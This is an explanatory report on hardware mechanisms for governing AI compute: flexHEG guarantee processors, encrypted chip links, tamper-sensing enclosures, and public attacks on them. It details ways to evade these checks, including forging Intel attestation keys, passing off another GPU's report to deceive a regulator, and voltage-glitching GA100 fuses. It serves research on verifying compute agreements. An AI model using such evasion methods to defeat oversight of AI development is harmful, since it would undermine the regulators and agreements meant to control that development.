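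Counting the operations behind a large model is harder because thousands of accelerators contribute to it. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 operations when only 3,000 took place. Each guarantee processor would therefore keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data, and send the whole list with its results. For a million accelerators, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

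A developer might also disguise the results of an earlier training run as new data from outside. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for outside data, or that the system could delay its use. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, combining runs to reach 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

### Encrypted links between accelerators

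Guarantee processors could also control which accelerators work together, through a procedure called encrypted cluster formation:

1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved partners, or asks an outside authority for permission and the keys.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each partner and sends the copies out.
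4. It encrypts all its outgoing data with the session key, so a device outside the group cannot read it.

To save work, each device uses the same session key for all its partners. But an attacker who breaks into one device gets the session keys of every device that sends data to it, and can read or forge their traffic.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting one byte takes about 50 operations, and that protecting it against alteration takes about 25 more. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, which gives the following costs:

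| Data to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink traffic | 900 | 6.75 × 10¹³ | about 3% |
| Memory traffic | 3,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 11% |
| PCIe traffic | 128 | 9.6 × 10¹² | about 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne mistakenly write 3,000, the figure for memory, in their PCIe calculation. Their answer of 0.5% is correct for the PCIe speed they give elsewhere, 128 gigabytes per second.

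These are rough estimates of the amount of arithmetic, and special-purpose circuits might do it more efficiently. They don't include the time data spends waiting. Asad and Grunseid's bandwidth measurements on the B200 suggest the overhead in practice could be well above 3%. Ansari considers it an open question how much sending everything through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

### Who can change the rules

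The rules in a flexHEG device would need updating as AI changes and as people find bugs. Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only if enough members of an approved group have signed it, for example five out of seven governments. Each version would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, so that owners have to install new rules. A device without a current version would lock or fall back to more restrictive baseline rules.

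Requiring a state's signature on every update would give that state a great deal of power. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, and could refuse to sign, disabling everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Letting a smaller group extend the old rules would prevent this, but that group could agree to stricter rules in public and then secretly sign an extension for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions, but leave the details to future research. Owners could also refuse to install corrections to the baseline rules.

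A physical attacker would have to get through the enclosure and then disable the guarantee processor or steal its keys. This would free only the accelerators in that enclosure, which might be one chip or a rack of 72. A flaw in the processor's firmware could let attackers bypass the controls on every unpatched device, and a badly written rule would let developers disguise forbidden work on all devices. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could assign thousands of experts to look for such flaws, or plant some while helping to design the system. They also think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they do not know the cost per device. Ansari considers one enclosed processor easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure.

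Even a guarantee processor that nobody can break could miss some forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues note that it could detect a model searching for security flaws but could not determine whether the user meant to repair or exploit them. A developer could also train several models within the limit and combine them outside the system. Petrie and colleagues expect the combination to be less capable than one large model, and suggest setting lower limits to allow for it.

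### Could software do the same job?

Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, argues that software could do much of this. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* offers some support, concluding that software-only location checks are feasible and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Ansari also cites work by Heim and colleagues, who rated it "highly feasible" to use cloud companies' existing billing records for oversight. They reported that software could recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use. No one has systematically tested whether this still works when customers try to disguise what they are doing.

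Software can also produce evidence about a particular training run by using a trusted execution environment to sign a record of the programs and data the developer used. An auditor can then examine that record. Petrie and Aarne say two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were working on this in 2025.

Proponents of these designs respond to the argument for software by saying that it can verify compliance but cannot enforce it. A signed record is hard to fake, but a developer can run a different program that produces no record. The think tank IFP adds that if the underlying hardware is insecure, there are many cheap ways to tamper with the software. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, could avoid this problem, but IFP thinks they require far too much computation for AI work.

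Heim's argument is strongest when a cloud company runs the chips and the developer cannot replace the monitoring software, and weaker when the developer owns the chips and does not fear being caught. Petrie and Aarne describe a compromise that would need no new hardware. Software would record what a chip did, and the regulator would renew the chip's firmware licence only after seeing an acceptable record. A developer who ran unrecorded work would lose the use of the chip when the licence ran out, unless they could also break the firmware.

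### What exists and how long the rest would take

Some claims about these designs can be checked on paper. Anyone can recalculate how much space the security blocks need, and an old licence fails against a new random number no matter who builds the chip. But a paper design can't show that a finished block resists glitches, that a chip with 80 billion transistors has no route around the blocks, or that firmware nobody has written yet will be free of programming mistakes. Petrie's lists of possible attacks are useful, but they include only attacks that someone has already thought of.

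There is little hardware to test. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail, but it works from outside the accelerator, not on the data path. In April 2026, Ansari rated embedded off-switches and flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Encrypted links are further along. Corvex put the encrypted GPU links of Nvidia's confidential mode into production in March, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026).

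Firmware licensing would be the quickest to develop. In 2024 Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year. A more secure version in hardware would take two to four years.

Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting putting them together. If the parts fitted easily into existing systems, deployment could follow within two to four years. IFP proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million, which would produce a prototype tested in realistic conditions and leave industry to develop the finished product.

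Building a guarantee processor into the accelerators would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started work at the end of 2026, older chips would therefore stop being useful for that development 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between 2030 and 2034.

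Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Built-in hardware can no longer meet that date. New firmware or add-on parts might still reach some of those data centres, but they would give weaker protection against an owner who can work on the chips in a laboratory.

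## Enclosures that detect or resist opening

FlexHEG and similar proposals rely on a secure enclosure, a casing that detects or resists opening, to keep the owner's tools away from the chip. Makers of bank security modules and payment terminals have used such casings for decades, but around electronics that are much smaller and run much cooler.

### How an enclosure senses an intruder

Most enclosures rely on a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth to cover the inside of the casing. A monitoring circuit repeatedly measures the mesh's resistance (how strongly it opposes a current) or its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage). A drill that cuts the conductor, or joins two neighbouring lines, changes the resistance. A metal tool can change the capacitance just by coming close.

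This monitoring can be fast and use very little power. Thales' *Mesh Sensor*, a circuit that designers can build into their own chips, measures resistance at 16 inputs. Thales says it detects tampering in under 100 microseconds and typically draws less than 4 microamps. Assuming a capacity of 220 milliamp-hours, a coin battery could supply 4 microamps for about six years, roughly twice the working life of an AI chip. The battery would run down sooner in practice because it would also have to power other sensors and the memory that holds the key.

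A mesh with more closely spaced lines can detect smaller holes. In a June 2026 talk, *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, jaseg surveyed about 30 devices and found that most of their meshes had features of 0.5 millimetres or more, so a thinner needle might pass between the lines. But the talk also reports that screen printing, the process used for keyboard membranes, can produce meshes at least as secure as those in most of the devices, so existing products are a poor guide to what an AI chip could have. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, reduce the need for fine lines by spinning the mesh at high speed and using motion sensors to detect any attempt to stop it. That might suit a small module, but it looks impractical for a server full of cables and coolant pipes.

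Radio sensing monitors the space inside the casing. A transmitter sends out radio waves, and a receiver records the pattern they form after bouncing off the boards and walls. An object pushed into the casing changes this pattern. *Anti-Tamper Radio* introduced the method in 2022, and *This Computer System Protects Itself Against Physical Intrusion* reports that the method detected objects 0.3 millimetres thick at any position and 0.1 millimetres thick at some. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes, so it is unclear how well the method would detect a glass or plastic tool.

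A follow-up study, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), describes two further problems. Fans disturb the signal, which is a problem in air-cooled servers. An attacker might also build or simulate a copy of the enclosure, learn how the signal responds to tampering, and manipulate it to hide an intrusion. The study proposes adding a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, which makes the signal pattern harder to predict.

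Halak explains in *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* that other sensors each cover a particular kind of attack. A light sensor can detect an open lid, a voltage sensor can detect glitches, and a temperature sensor can detect chilling, which attackers use because very cold memory keeps its contents for a while after losing power. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation and lasers, and would let several sensors trigger the response independently so that an attacker can't defeat them all at a single point.

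The sensing has to continue when the power is off. Otherwise, O'Gara and colleagues warn, an attacker could unplug the hardware and work on it undisturbed. A battery keeps the sensors running, but when it runs down, the key is lost even if no one has attacked the chip. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, bunnie studios' assessment of a handheld device, describes keys in memory that needs constant power as unsuitable for storing valuable secrets over the long term.

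### Enclosures that generate their own key

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, removes the need to store a key. The lines in each mesh vary slightly in width and spacing, so no two meshes are identical. At start-up, the chip measures these variations and computes a secret key from them. Nothing secret remains in memory when the power is off, so the enclosure needs no battery to guard it. If someone drills through the enclosure while the power is off, the measurements change and the chip computes the wrong key the next time it starts.

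As an invented example, suppose the chip measures 256 points on the mesh and records a 1 for each reading above 100 and a 0 for each one below. A point that normally reads 104 might read 102 on a warm day, which still gives a 1, but a hole nearby might lower it to 90, which gives a 0. Some points will read so close to 100 that their bits change without any attack. The chip therefore needs error correction, which might recover the right key if up to ten bits are wrong. But an attacker whose hole changes only eight bits could then get the key. The more heat and ageing the design has to tolerate, the larger the hole an attacker can make without destroying the key.

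Researchers have been developing these enclosures since at least 2018. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) cites a design from that year for a battery-free envelope called B-TREPID. Petrie and Aarne write that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, and that the computed key passes through wires and registers that an attacker might probe. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that addresses both problems. After start-up, its measuring circuit switches to continuous monitoring and deletes the key if it detects tampering.

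Destroying the key also doesn't necessarily stop the chip from working. A manufacturer could make the chip depend on the key by encrypting the firmware with it. However, Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner who obtained one unencrypted copy, perhaps from a dishonest employee, could use it on every chip. No improvement to the enclosure would prevent such a class break.

### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

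The simplest response to tampering is to erase the keys, as some commercial security modules already do. A chip that has lost its signing key can no longer produce valid attestation reports, so a regulator who checks regularly will notice. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that stops sending it. This may be enough against covert attackers.

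An overt attacker doesn't care about the missing signal. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the GPU needs in order to start, but the circuits themselves would still work, and the attacker might find another way to start them. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker can get around the rules. They describe three ways to do it:

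- **Antifuses** are tiny connections that start open and close permanently when a high voltage passes through them. A manufacturer could spread thousands or millions across the chip and design it to work only while they remain open. They have to be part of the chip's design from the start.
- **Capacitors** store charge and could release it as a surge that burns out vital circuits. An outside company could add them to existing hardware.
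- **Nanothermite** is a material that burns at very high temperature. A thin layer on the chip could destroy it when a small electrical pulse sets it off, but this is more experimental.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at BSides Las Vegas, reports tests of small explosive charges on an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. Some arrangements of the charges pulverised the chip, but others left it intact. The talk leaves developing a safe container to future work, so its claim that the method is suitable for immediate deployment is hard to accept. Operators would also need permits and trained staff. For new chips, antifuses look far more practical.

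### Certified modules and the IBM coprocessor

Some of the best public evidence on finished enclosures comes from FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test each device and assign it one of four security levels. Level 4, the highest, requires an envelope that is very likely to detect penetration from any direction and that immediately erases the unprotected keys. The device must also stay secure at voltages and temperatures outside its normal range. The current version, FIPS 140-3, adds a requirement to protect against deliberately induced faults.

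Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They know of no public break of any of them, though the two companies disclose little about how the protection works. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a state that defeated one of the devices would have good reason to keep quiet. The rating also shows only that a device met a fixed set of requirements, not how much a state would have to spend to defeat it.

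A strong enclosure does not protect keys from flaws in the software that handles them. The IBM 4758, an older coprocessor card that banks used to protect customers' PINs, had hardware certified at Level 4 under an earlier version of the standard. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, researchers at the University of Cambridge, found a way to extract its keys without opening the enclosure. IBM's banking software let authorised users combine parts of keys, and a sequence of permitted commands produced a key weak enough to find by trial and error. The search took about two days on a $995 circuit board. The researchers could then make the card export its other keys in a form they could decrypt.

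The attack needed about 20 minutes with the card and a permission that a dishonest bank employee might have. IBM later corrected the software, which the certificate had not covered. On an AI chip, the same kind of mistake could occur in the guarantee processor's firmware, and the owner would already have all the access an attacker needs.

### A cheap mesh monitor

Good meshes have usually required special materials and expensive monitoring. Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, built a monitor from standard parts costing less than €10 and used ordinary circuit boards as the mesh. (Götte also gave the June survey talk, under the name jaseg.)

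In time-domain reflectometry, the monitor sends a sharp electrical pulse into the mesh and times the echoes, which form a pattern specific to that mesh. Damage adds another echo. The prototype can distinguish events less than 200 picoseconds apart, 25 times better than earlier work. A signal in a circuit board travels roughly three centimetres in that time, and the pulse travels out and back, so the monitor can locate a disturbance to within about 1.5 centimetres.

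The researchers made about 120 test meshes and plugged them into a measuring board on a laboratory bench. They tried several kinds of attack, including touching the mesh with an oscilloscope probe and soldering tiny wires to it, and their software detected every one. According to Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026), the monitor could also detect temperature changes and tell apart copies of the same mesh.

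These results cover only contact with the mesh, not an attacker who goes around it through a cooling opening, exploits a flaw in the monitor's firmware, or images the contents with X-rays. According to Hackaday, getting past the mesh itself would take great skill and custom equipment, such as a non-conductive drill bit. The tests were also too few to rule out a low rate of missed attacks. Even if the researchers had attacked 120 meshes once each and detected every attack, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. A miss rate of 2.5% would be low enough to deter someone who has to tamper with thousands of chips without being caught, but would be less of a deterrent to someone who needs only one key.

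### Getting 1,200 watts out of a sealed box

Electronics that produce little heat can be enclosed in solid resin, but an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts and needs a cooler. Petrie and Aarne consider placing the enclosure's boundary either between the chip and its cooler or around both.

A layer between the chip and the cooler has to conduct heat extremely well. Many meshes use flexible circuits, often made from a plastic called polyimide. If a polyimide layer 0.05 millimetres thick covered a chip with an area of 1,600 square millimetres, pushing 1,200 watts through it at a typical conductivity of 0.12 watts per metre per degree would require a temperature difference of about 310°C, which would destroy the chip. A ceramic layer that conducted heat 100 times better would need a difference of only about 3°C, so the approach may be possible, but not with the most familiar materials.

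Putting the cooler inside the enclosure avoids this problem, but air or liquid then has to cross the boundary. If water warms by 10°C as it passes through, each chip needs about 1.7 litres per minute and the 72 GPUs in a rack need about 124, and every pipe carrying that water is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal-coated foam. The foam would block any straight path into the enclosure, and a radio sensor could monitor its shape. A similar barrier might work for liquid. Alternatively, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no liquid crosses the boundary.

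These designs need custom engineering for each type of hardware. Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) consider enclosure-based detection very effective against attempts to reach a chip from its back side, but too costly and specialised for existing systems. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra cost of 1–2% would typically be a significant burden on developers. That is $300–600 for a chip with an assumed price of $30,000. A €10 monitor costs far less than this, but sealed cooling and difficult repairs might cost more.

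### False alarms across 100,000 chips

An enclosure sensitive enough to detect a fine needle may also react to vibration, heat or ageing. If we assume each enclosure has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, 100,000 chips in separate enclosures would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed a $30,000 chip, the annual loss would be $3 million, or 0.1% of what the chips cost, which an operator could probably tolerate.

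Such a low rate is hard to achieve because the monitors make so many checks. At one check per second, 100,000 monitors make about 3.15 trillion checks a year. If one check in 10,000 wrongly indicated tampering, the monitors would raise 315 million false alarms a year. Requiring three bad readings in a row would cut this to about three a year, if the errors were independent.

Bad readings in a data centre often wouldn't be independent. A failed coolant pump could heat thousands of enclosures at once and give them all several bad readings in a row. If the enclosures responded by destroying their chips, a pump failure or a saboteur who interfered with the cooling could destroy much of a cluster. Waiting for three bad readings before responding would also give a real attacker a few seconds to disable the monitor or the response.

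O'Gara and colleagues propose that different sensors check and trigger one another. This helps, but designers still have to choose how to combine the sensors. If two must agree before the chip responds, an attacker has to fool only one, but if either can trigger a response alone, their false alarms add up. A sensible compromise might be to pause the chip at the first warning and destroy it only on much stronger evidence, provided that an attacker couldn't use the pause to complete the attack.

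### Chip, tray, rack or building

An enclosure can surround anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. The figures below assume 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, with four GPUs per tray.

| Boundary | Number of enclosures | GPUs exposed by one breach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,000 | 1 | Removing heat through or around a very thin layer |
| Tray | 25,000 | 4 | Letting coolant and cables in |
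| Rack | about 1,400 | 72 | Repairing faulty parts |
| Building | 1 | 100,000 | Controlling everyone who works inside |

An enclosure around the chip is the hardest to attack and gives an attacker the least reward. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with the logic inside would require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. The manufacturer could also add the enclosure early in production, which would protect the chip during shipping. However, the chip would have to encrypt all data leaving it, including the very fast traffic between GPUs. With an enclosure around the rack, NVLink traffic stays inside, and only data travelling to other racks needs encryption.

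Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip, but they make repairs harder. Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after the manufacturer has sealed it. Suppose 5% of GPUs fail each year. A tray of four then has an 81% chance of having no failures in a year, but a rack of 72 has only a 2.5% chance. After three years, about ten of the rack's GPUs would have failed.

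Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare GPUs so that the rack can keep working when a GPU fails. They think this would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip connects to its neighbours in a grid and a failed chip disrupts the routes around it. If technicians have to open the enclosure, someone must supervise them and reseal it. Inspectors would also have to prevent owners from swapping parts during repairs. O'Gara and colleagues propose pairing components, so that each part checks the others' identities and does not work in an unfamiliar combination.

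Guards and cameras can provide much of the protection for a whole building. *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, a comment on an online forum, describes keeping GPUs in something like a military base. Technicians could then open the boxes for repairs, and the anti-tamper hardware would only have to slow a thief down, as long as someone noticed the break-in. This works only if the guards want to keep the attacker out. If the attacker owns the building, the guards would have to answer to a regulator or a foreign government, and a state that has decided to break an agreement can expel them.

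A design can also combine these boundaries. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for secure buildings with controlled entrances, shielded racks, and accelerators that protect models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. The standard is designed to protect a developer's models from outsiders, but layers could also help against an owner. A locked rack makes it harder to bring laboratory tools near the chip's own enclosure, and the owner has to get through the rack before removing the chip.

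### What exists for AI chips, and what a state could do

There is little public evidence from enclosures built for modern accelerators. TamperSec is developing such enclosures, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h on LessWrong. The post describes a product that prevents modifications at the scale of nanometres, but gives no test results. *Goos-Hanchen-Shift Photonic Sensor for Nanometer-Scale Delayering and Tamper Detection in Semiconductor Packages* (2026) proposes an optical sensor inside the chip's package that would detect someone removing thin layers of material to reach the circuits. Such a sensor might eventually protect a chip after an attacker has got through the outer casing.

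Security specialists still treat a strong enclosure for AI hardware as something yet to be developed. More than 20 experts from industry, government and other organisations helped Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rank the field's needs in *AI Security Priorities*, and a tamper-proof module to protect model weights came eighth in importance. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges.

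Petrie and Aarne doubt that today's best enclosures would stop a state, though they mention rumours of more advanced work in private US government projects. They think physical security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, and note that manufacturers commonly keep their designs secret. But relying on secrecy would be a serious weakness in an international agreement. A state would want to examine an enclosure before allowing it around its own chips, to make sure that nobody could use it to spy on or disable them, and the examination would reveal much of what the state needed to plan an attack.

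## Laboratory attacks on secure hardware

There are few public tests of enclosures for AI chips, but researchers have repeatedly attacked the kinds of processor that would go inside them. Some attacks would let an owner send a regulator a false report, and others make a chip perform functions its maker had locked. The servers and graphics cards in these experiments had no sealed enclosure, so the results show what an owner could do to today's products, or to a future chip after getting through its enclosure.

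### Reading memory outside the processor

A server's processor keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. A TEE encrypts its data before sending it to the modules. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or alter the signals. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published attacks that used interposers against the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers.

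Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters the signals. Intel (2025) explains that the interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory, which lets an attacker read and write data inside SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs. The device cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven. Battering RAM also got around the software fixes that Intel and AMD had released for a 2024 attack by the same team.

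WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records the signals. It produced a working signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum. Both attacks targeted servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

The WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5, the current type of memory, and called the new attack TEE.fail. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the attack also works on AMD's Zen 5 servers. They built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment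 at around $170,000.

The researchers' equipment could watch only one memory channel, but the Intel servers needed at least eight memory modules to switch on the TEE. They got around this by changing the operating system so that the data they wanted went to the module they were watching. An outside thief might find that difficult, but an owner already controls the operating system.

### Why repeated ciphertext gives away a key

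TEE.fail exploits deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes either "approve" or "refuse" to one location every minute, and an interposer records only two ciphertexts, A and B. An attacker who knows that A appeared when the program approved the first request can read every later decision without breaking the encryption or having the key.

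Chuang and colleagues applied this idea to digital signatures. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number, *k*, and uses it a few bits at a time to look up values in a table. The interposer records the ciphertext of each table entry as the program fills the table, and later records which ciphertext the program reads at each lookup. With a 16-entry table, for example, each lookup reveals four bits of *k*, so 64 lookups reveal all of a 256-bit *k*.

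Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy *s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *d*, where *h* is the fingerprint of the signed message and *d* is the private key. If *s* is 5, *k* is 8, *h* is 4 and *r* is 3, then 40 = 4 + 3*d*, so *d* is 12. Real signatures use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, but the equation is just as easy to solve. The researchers needed to observe only one signature.

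Mixing a changing number into each encryption would prevent this, because the same data would look different each time it was encrypted. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used this stronger encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped it on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions) can fix the encryption in current CPUs, so servers already sold will stay vulnerable.

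AMD's newest servers prevent the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's ciphertext. This stops software-based attacks, but an interposer can still read the ciphertext from the wires. Researchers used one to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

### A real GPU report from another computer

On Intel servers, trust in every attestation report ultimately depends on a key held by a small Intel-signed program. The researchers extracted this key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any report, on any CPU and without a working TEE.

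They also got past Nvidia's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU, by presenting a valid report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that an Nvidia report does not identify the virtual machine that is using the GPU. The researchers ran a programming notebook and a chatbot interface with no TEE protection, and both passed attestation using a borrowed Nvidia report and a forged Intel one.

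An owner could deceive a regulator in the same way. The regulator would receive a real report from an H100 and a forged CPU report describing approved software, while the forbidden work ran on other GPUs. This is a serious problem for the proposal to have a TEE sign a record of each training run, because an owner with the CPU key could forge the record.

A May 2026 draft at the IETF, an internet standards organisation, describes a combined report that ties an Intel virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud to its Nvidia GPUs. Combined reports should make borrowing harder, but someone who has stolen the CPU's key can still forge the CPU's part of the report.

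Chuang and colleagues suggest two other defences: checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting reports only from particular CPUs known to be in one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also aims to verify that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. These defences suit a customer who trusts the data centre's operator, but if the operator is suspected of cheating, someone else has to guard the machines.

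### "Out of scope"

Intel repeats in its announcement that its TEEs are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it does not plan to provide mitigations. Nvidia aims to withstand interposers but leaves the protection of main memory to the CPU makers, who treat such attacks as out of scope.

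This is a reasonable position in an ordinary cloud, where the operator has good reason to guard the machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. But a developer that trains its own models on its own chips both runs the chips and controls the data. Only the chipmaker, which secures the chips, is independent of the developer, and it has said that it does not defend against someone in the developer's position.

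Some blockchain networks already have this problem, because they let strangers join with their own hardware as long as it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues tested BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum system that uses Intel's TEE to stop operators from exploiting users' transactions. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. The WireTap paper recommends that such networks stop trusting arbitrary participants. A regulator that followed this advice would accept reports only from sites it had some other reason to trust, which would remove much of the benefit of checking chips remotely.

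### Making a chip skip a check

An interposer can read secrets that leave the processor, but many locks and keys stay inside it. Attackers can target these with fault injection, or glitching. Circuits need a steady voltage, and a very brief drop can make a chip misread a value or skip an instruction. If the chip skips the instruction "stop if the signature is invalid", it continues even with an invalid signature. Most glitches do nothing or crash the chip, so the attacker tries repeatedly with slightly different timing.

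*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an attack on the root of trust of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor used in cars. Nvidia had included a hidden start-up program for factory testing and used fuses to disable it before sale. The researchers switched it back on with a voltage glitch, which let them run their own code with the highest privileges and extract keys that the chip used later in the boot process.

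In November 2026 a hardware researcher carried out a similar attack on a data-centre GPU. Nvidia uses a piece of silicon called the GA100 in almost 20 products, including the A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, and the CMP 170HX, a card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia disabled much of the mining card's memory and many of its computing units, partly by setting electronic fuses in the chip. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) found that a well-timed voltage glitch removes the protection on these fuses, so that an owner can blow any of them.

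Blowing a fuse is permanent, so careful designers make sure it can only add restrictions to a chip. But blowing certain fuses on the GA100 removes restrictions, and Kate used this to increase the card's usable memory from 8 to 80 gigabytes. The modified card also had more working computing units than Nvidia enables in the A100, and it ran one arithmetic test 18% faster than an A100. Kate reported the flaw to Nvidia before publishing.

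The attack is cheap but slow. Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, puts the cost of the circuit board at $8–10 and warns that a mistake can permanently ruin the card. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, says that finding the right glitch takes between one and 48 hours and that the settings differ from chip to chip. Of the ten 8-gigabyte cards that Kate examined, nine had 80 gigabytes of working memory and one had 64. Popular AI (2026) reports in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* that other owners have since reproduced the attack with a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a cheap hobbyist board.

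This attack is some of the best evidence on locks inside AI chips, because the lock was in the same silicon as a leading AI accelerator and the chip's owners wanted to remove it. But Nvidia designed the lock to separate two products, and it contained a basic mistake. The GA100 is older than the H100, and the attack did not extract an attestation key.

A firmware licensing scheme might use fuses to record the licences a chip has already accepted. One of the glitches Kate describes makes the GA100 read all its fuses as zero. If a chip with such a scheme could still start in that state, it would have no record of its used licences and might accept them again.

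### Detecting glitches

Designers can add circuits that detect a sudden change in voltage and reset the chip. Raspberry Pi put such detectors in its RP2350 microcontroller and invited hackers to extract a secret from it. Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the packaging and fired laser pulses at the back of the silicon. The detectors did not trigger because a laser disturbs one small area without changing the supply voltage.

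The detectors are still useful, because a voltage glitch needs only a few wires and a cheap board, while a laser attack needs a custom optical system and a chip with its back exposed. A large AI chip would be harder to attack with a laser than a microcontroller, because it sits under a cooler, needs hundreds of watts while it runs, and has a much larger area of silicon in which the attacker must find the right spot. A design that spread its checks across thousands of circuits would require many successful laser pulses, whereas the RP2350 required only one.

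### The same silicon, unlocked by software

Two months before Kate's post, another group removed many of the CMP 170HX's restrictions without touching the hardware. Krohn (2026) explains how in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a German hacker conference. Nvidia publishes two versions of each piece of GA100 firmware, one for products and one for testing, and encrypts them with different keys. The encryption was deterministic, like that on Intel's servers, so the blank space at the end of each file produced the same pattern repeatedly. This helped the group work out the test key, which was a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant.

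The group could then read the code, and they found a programming error in a part that helps start the GPU. They exploited it to run their own instructions on the card. Nvidia had signed the faulty program, so the group did not need to forge a signature. Petrie warned of the same danger for firmware licences.

Krohn concluded that the card's limits came from its firmware, not its fuses. Kate's results suggest that this was only partly right. The software method unlocks 64 gigabytes, but an owner has to change the fuses to get the remaining 16. Popular AI describes the software method as a reversible change to the Linux driver that needs no soldering. Someone without hardware skills can therefore get most of the benefit, although finding the flaw took a lot of expertise.

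### Side channels

A chip's power consumption and the radio waves it emits vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. In a side-channel attack, an attacker measures these variations while the chip uses a secret key, then uses the measurements to work out the key. Suppose a chip does one multiplication for each 0 in its key and two for each 1. A recording of its power use would show a short burst for each 0 and a long burst for each 1, so the attacker could read the key directly from the recording. Designers avoid such obvious patterns, so attackers usually have to record many operations and look for small statistical differences.

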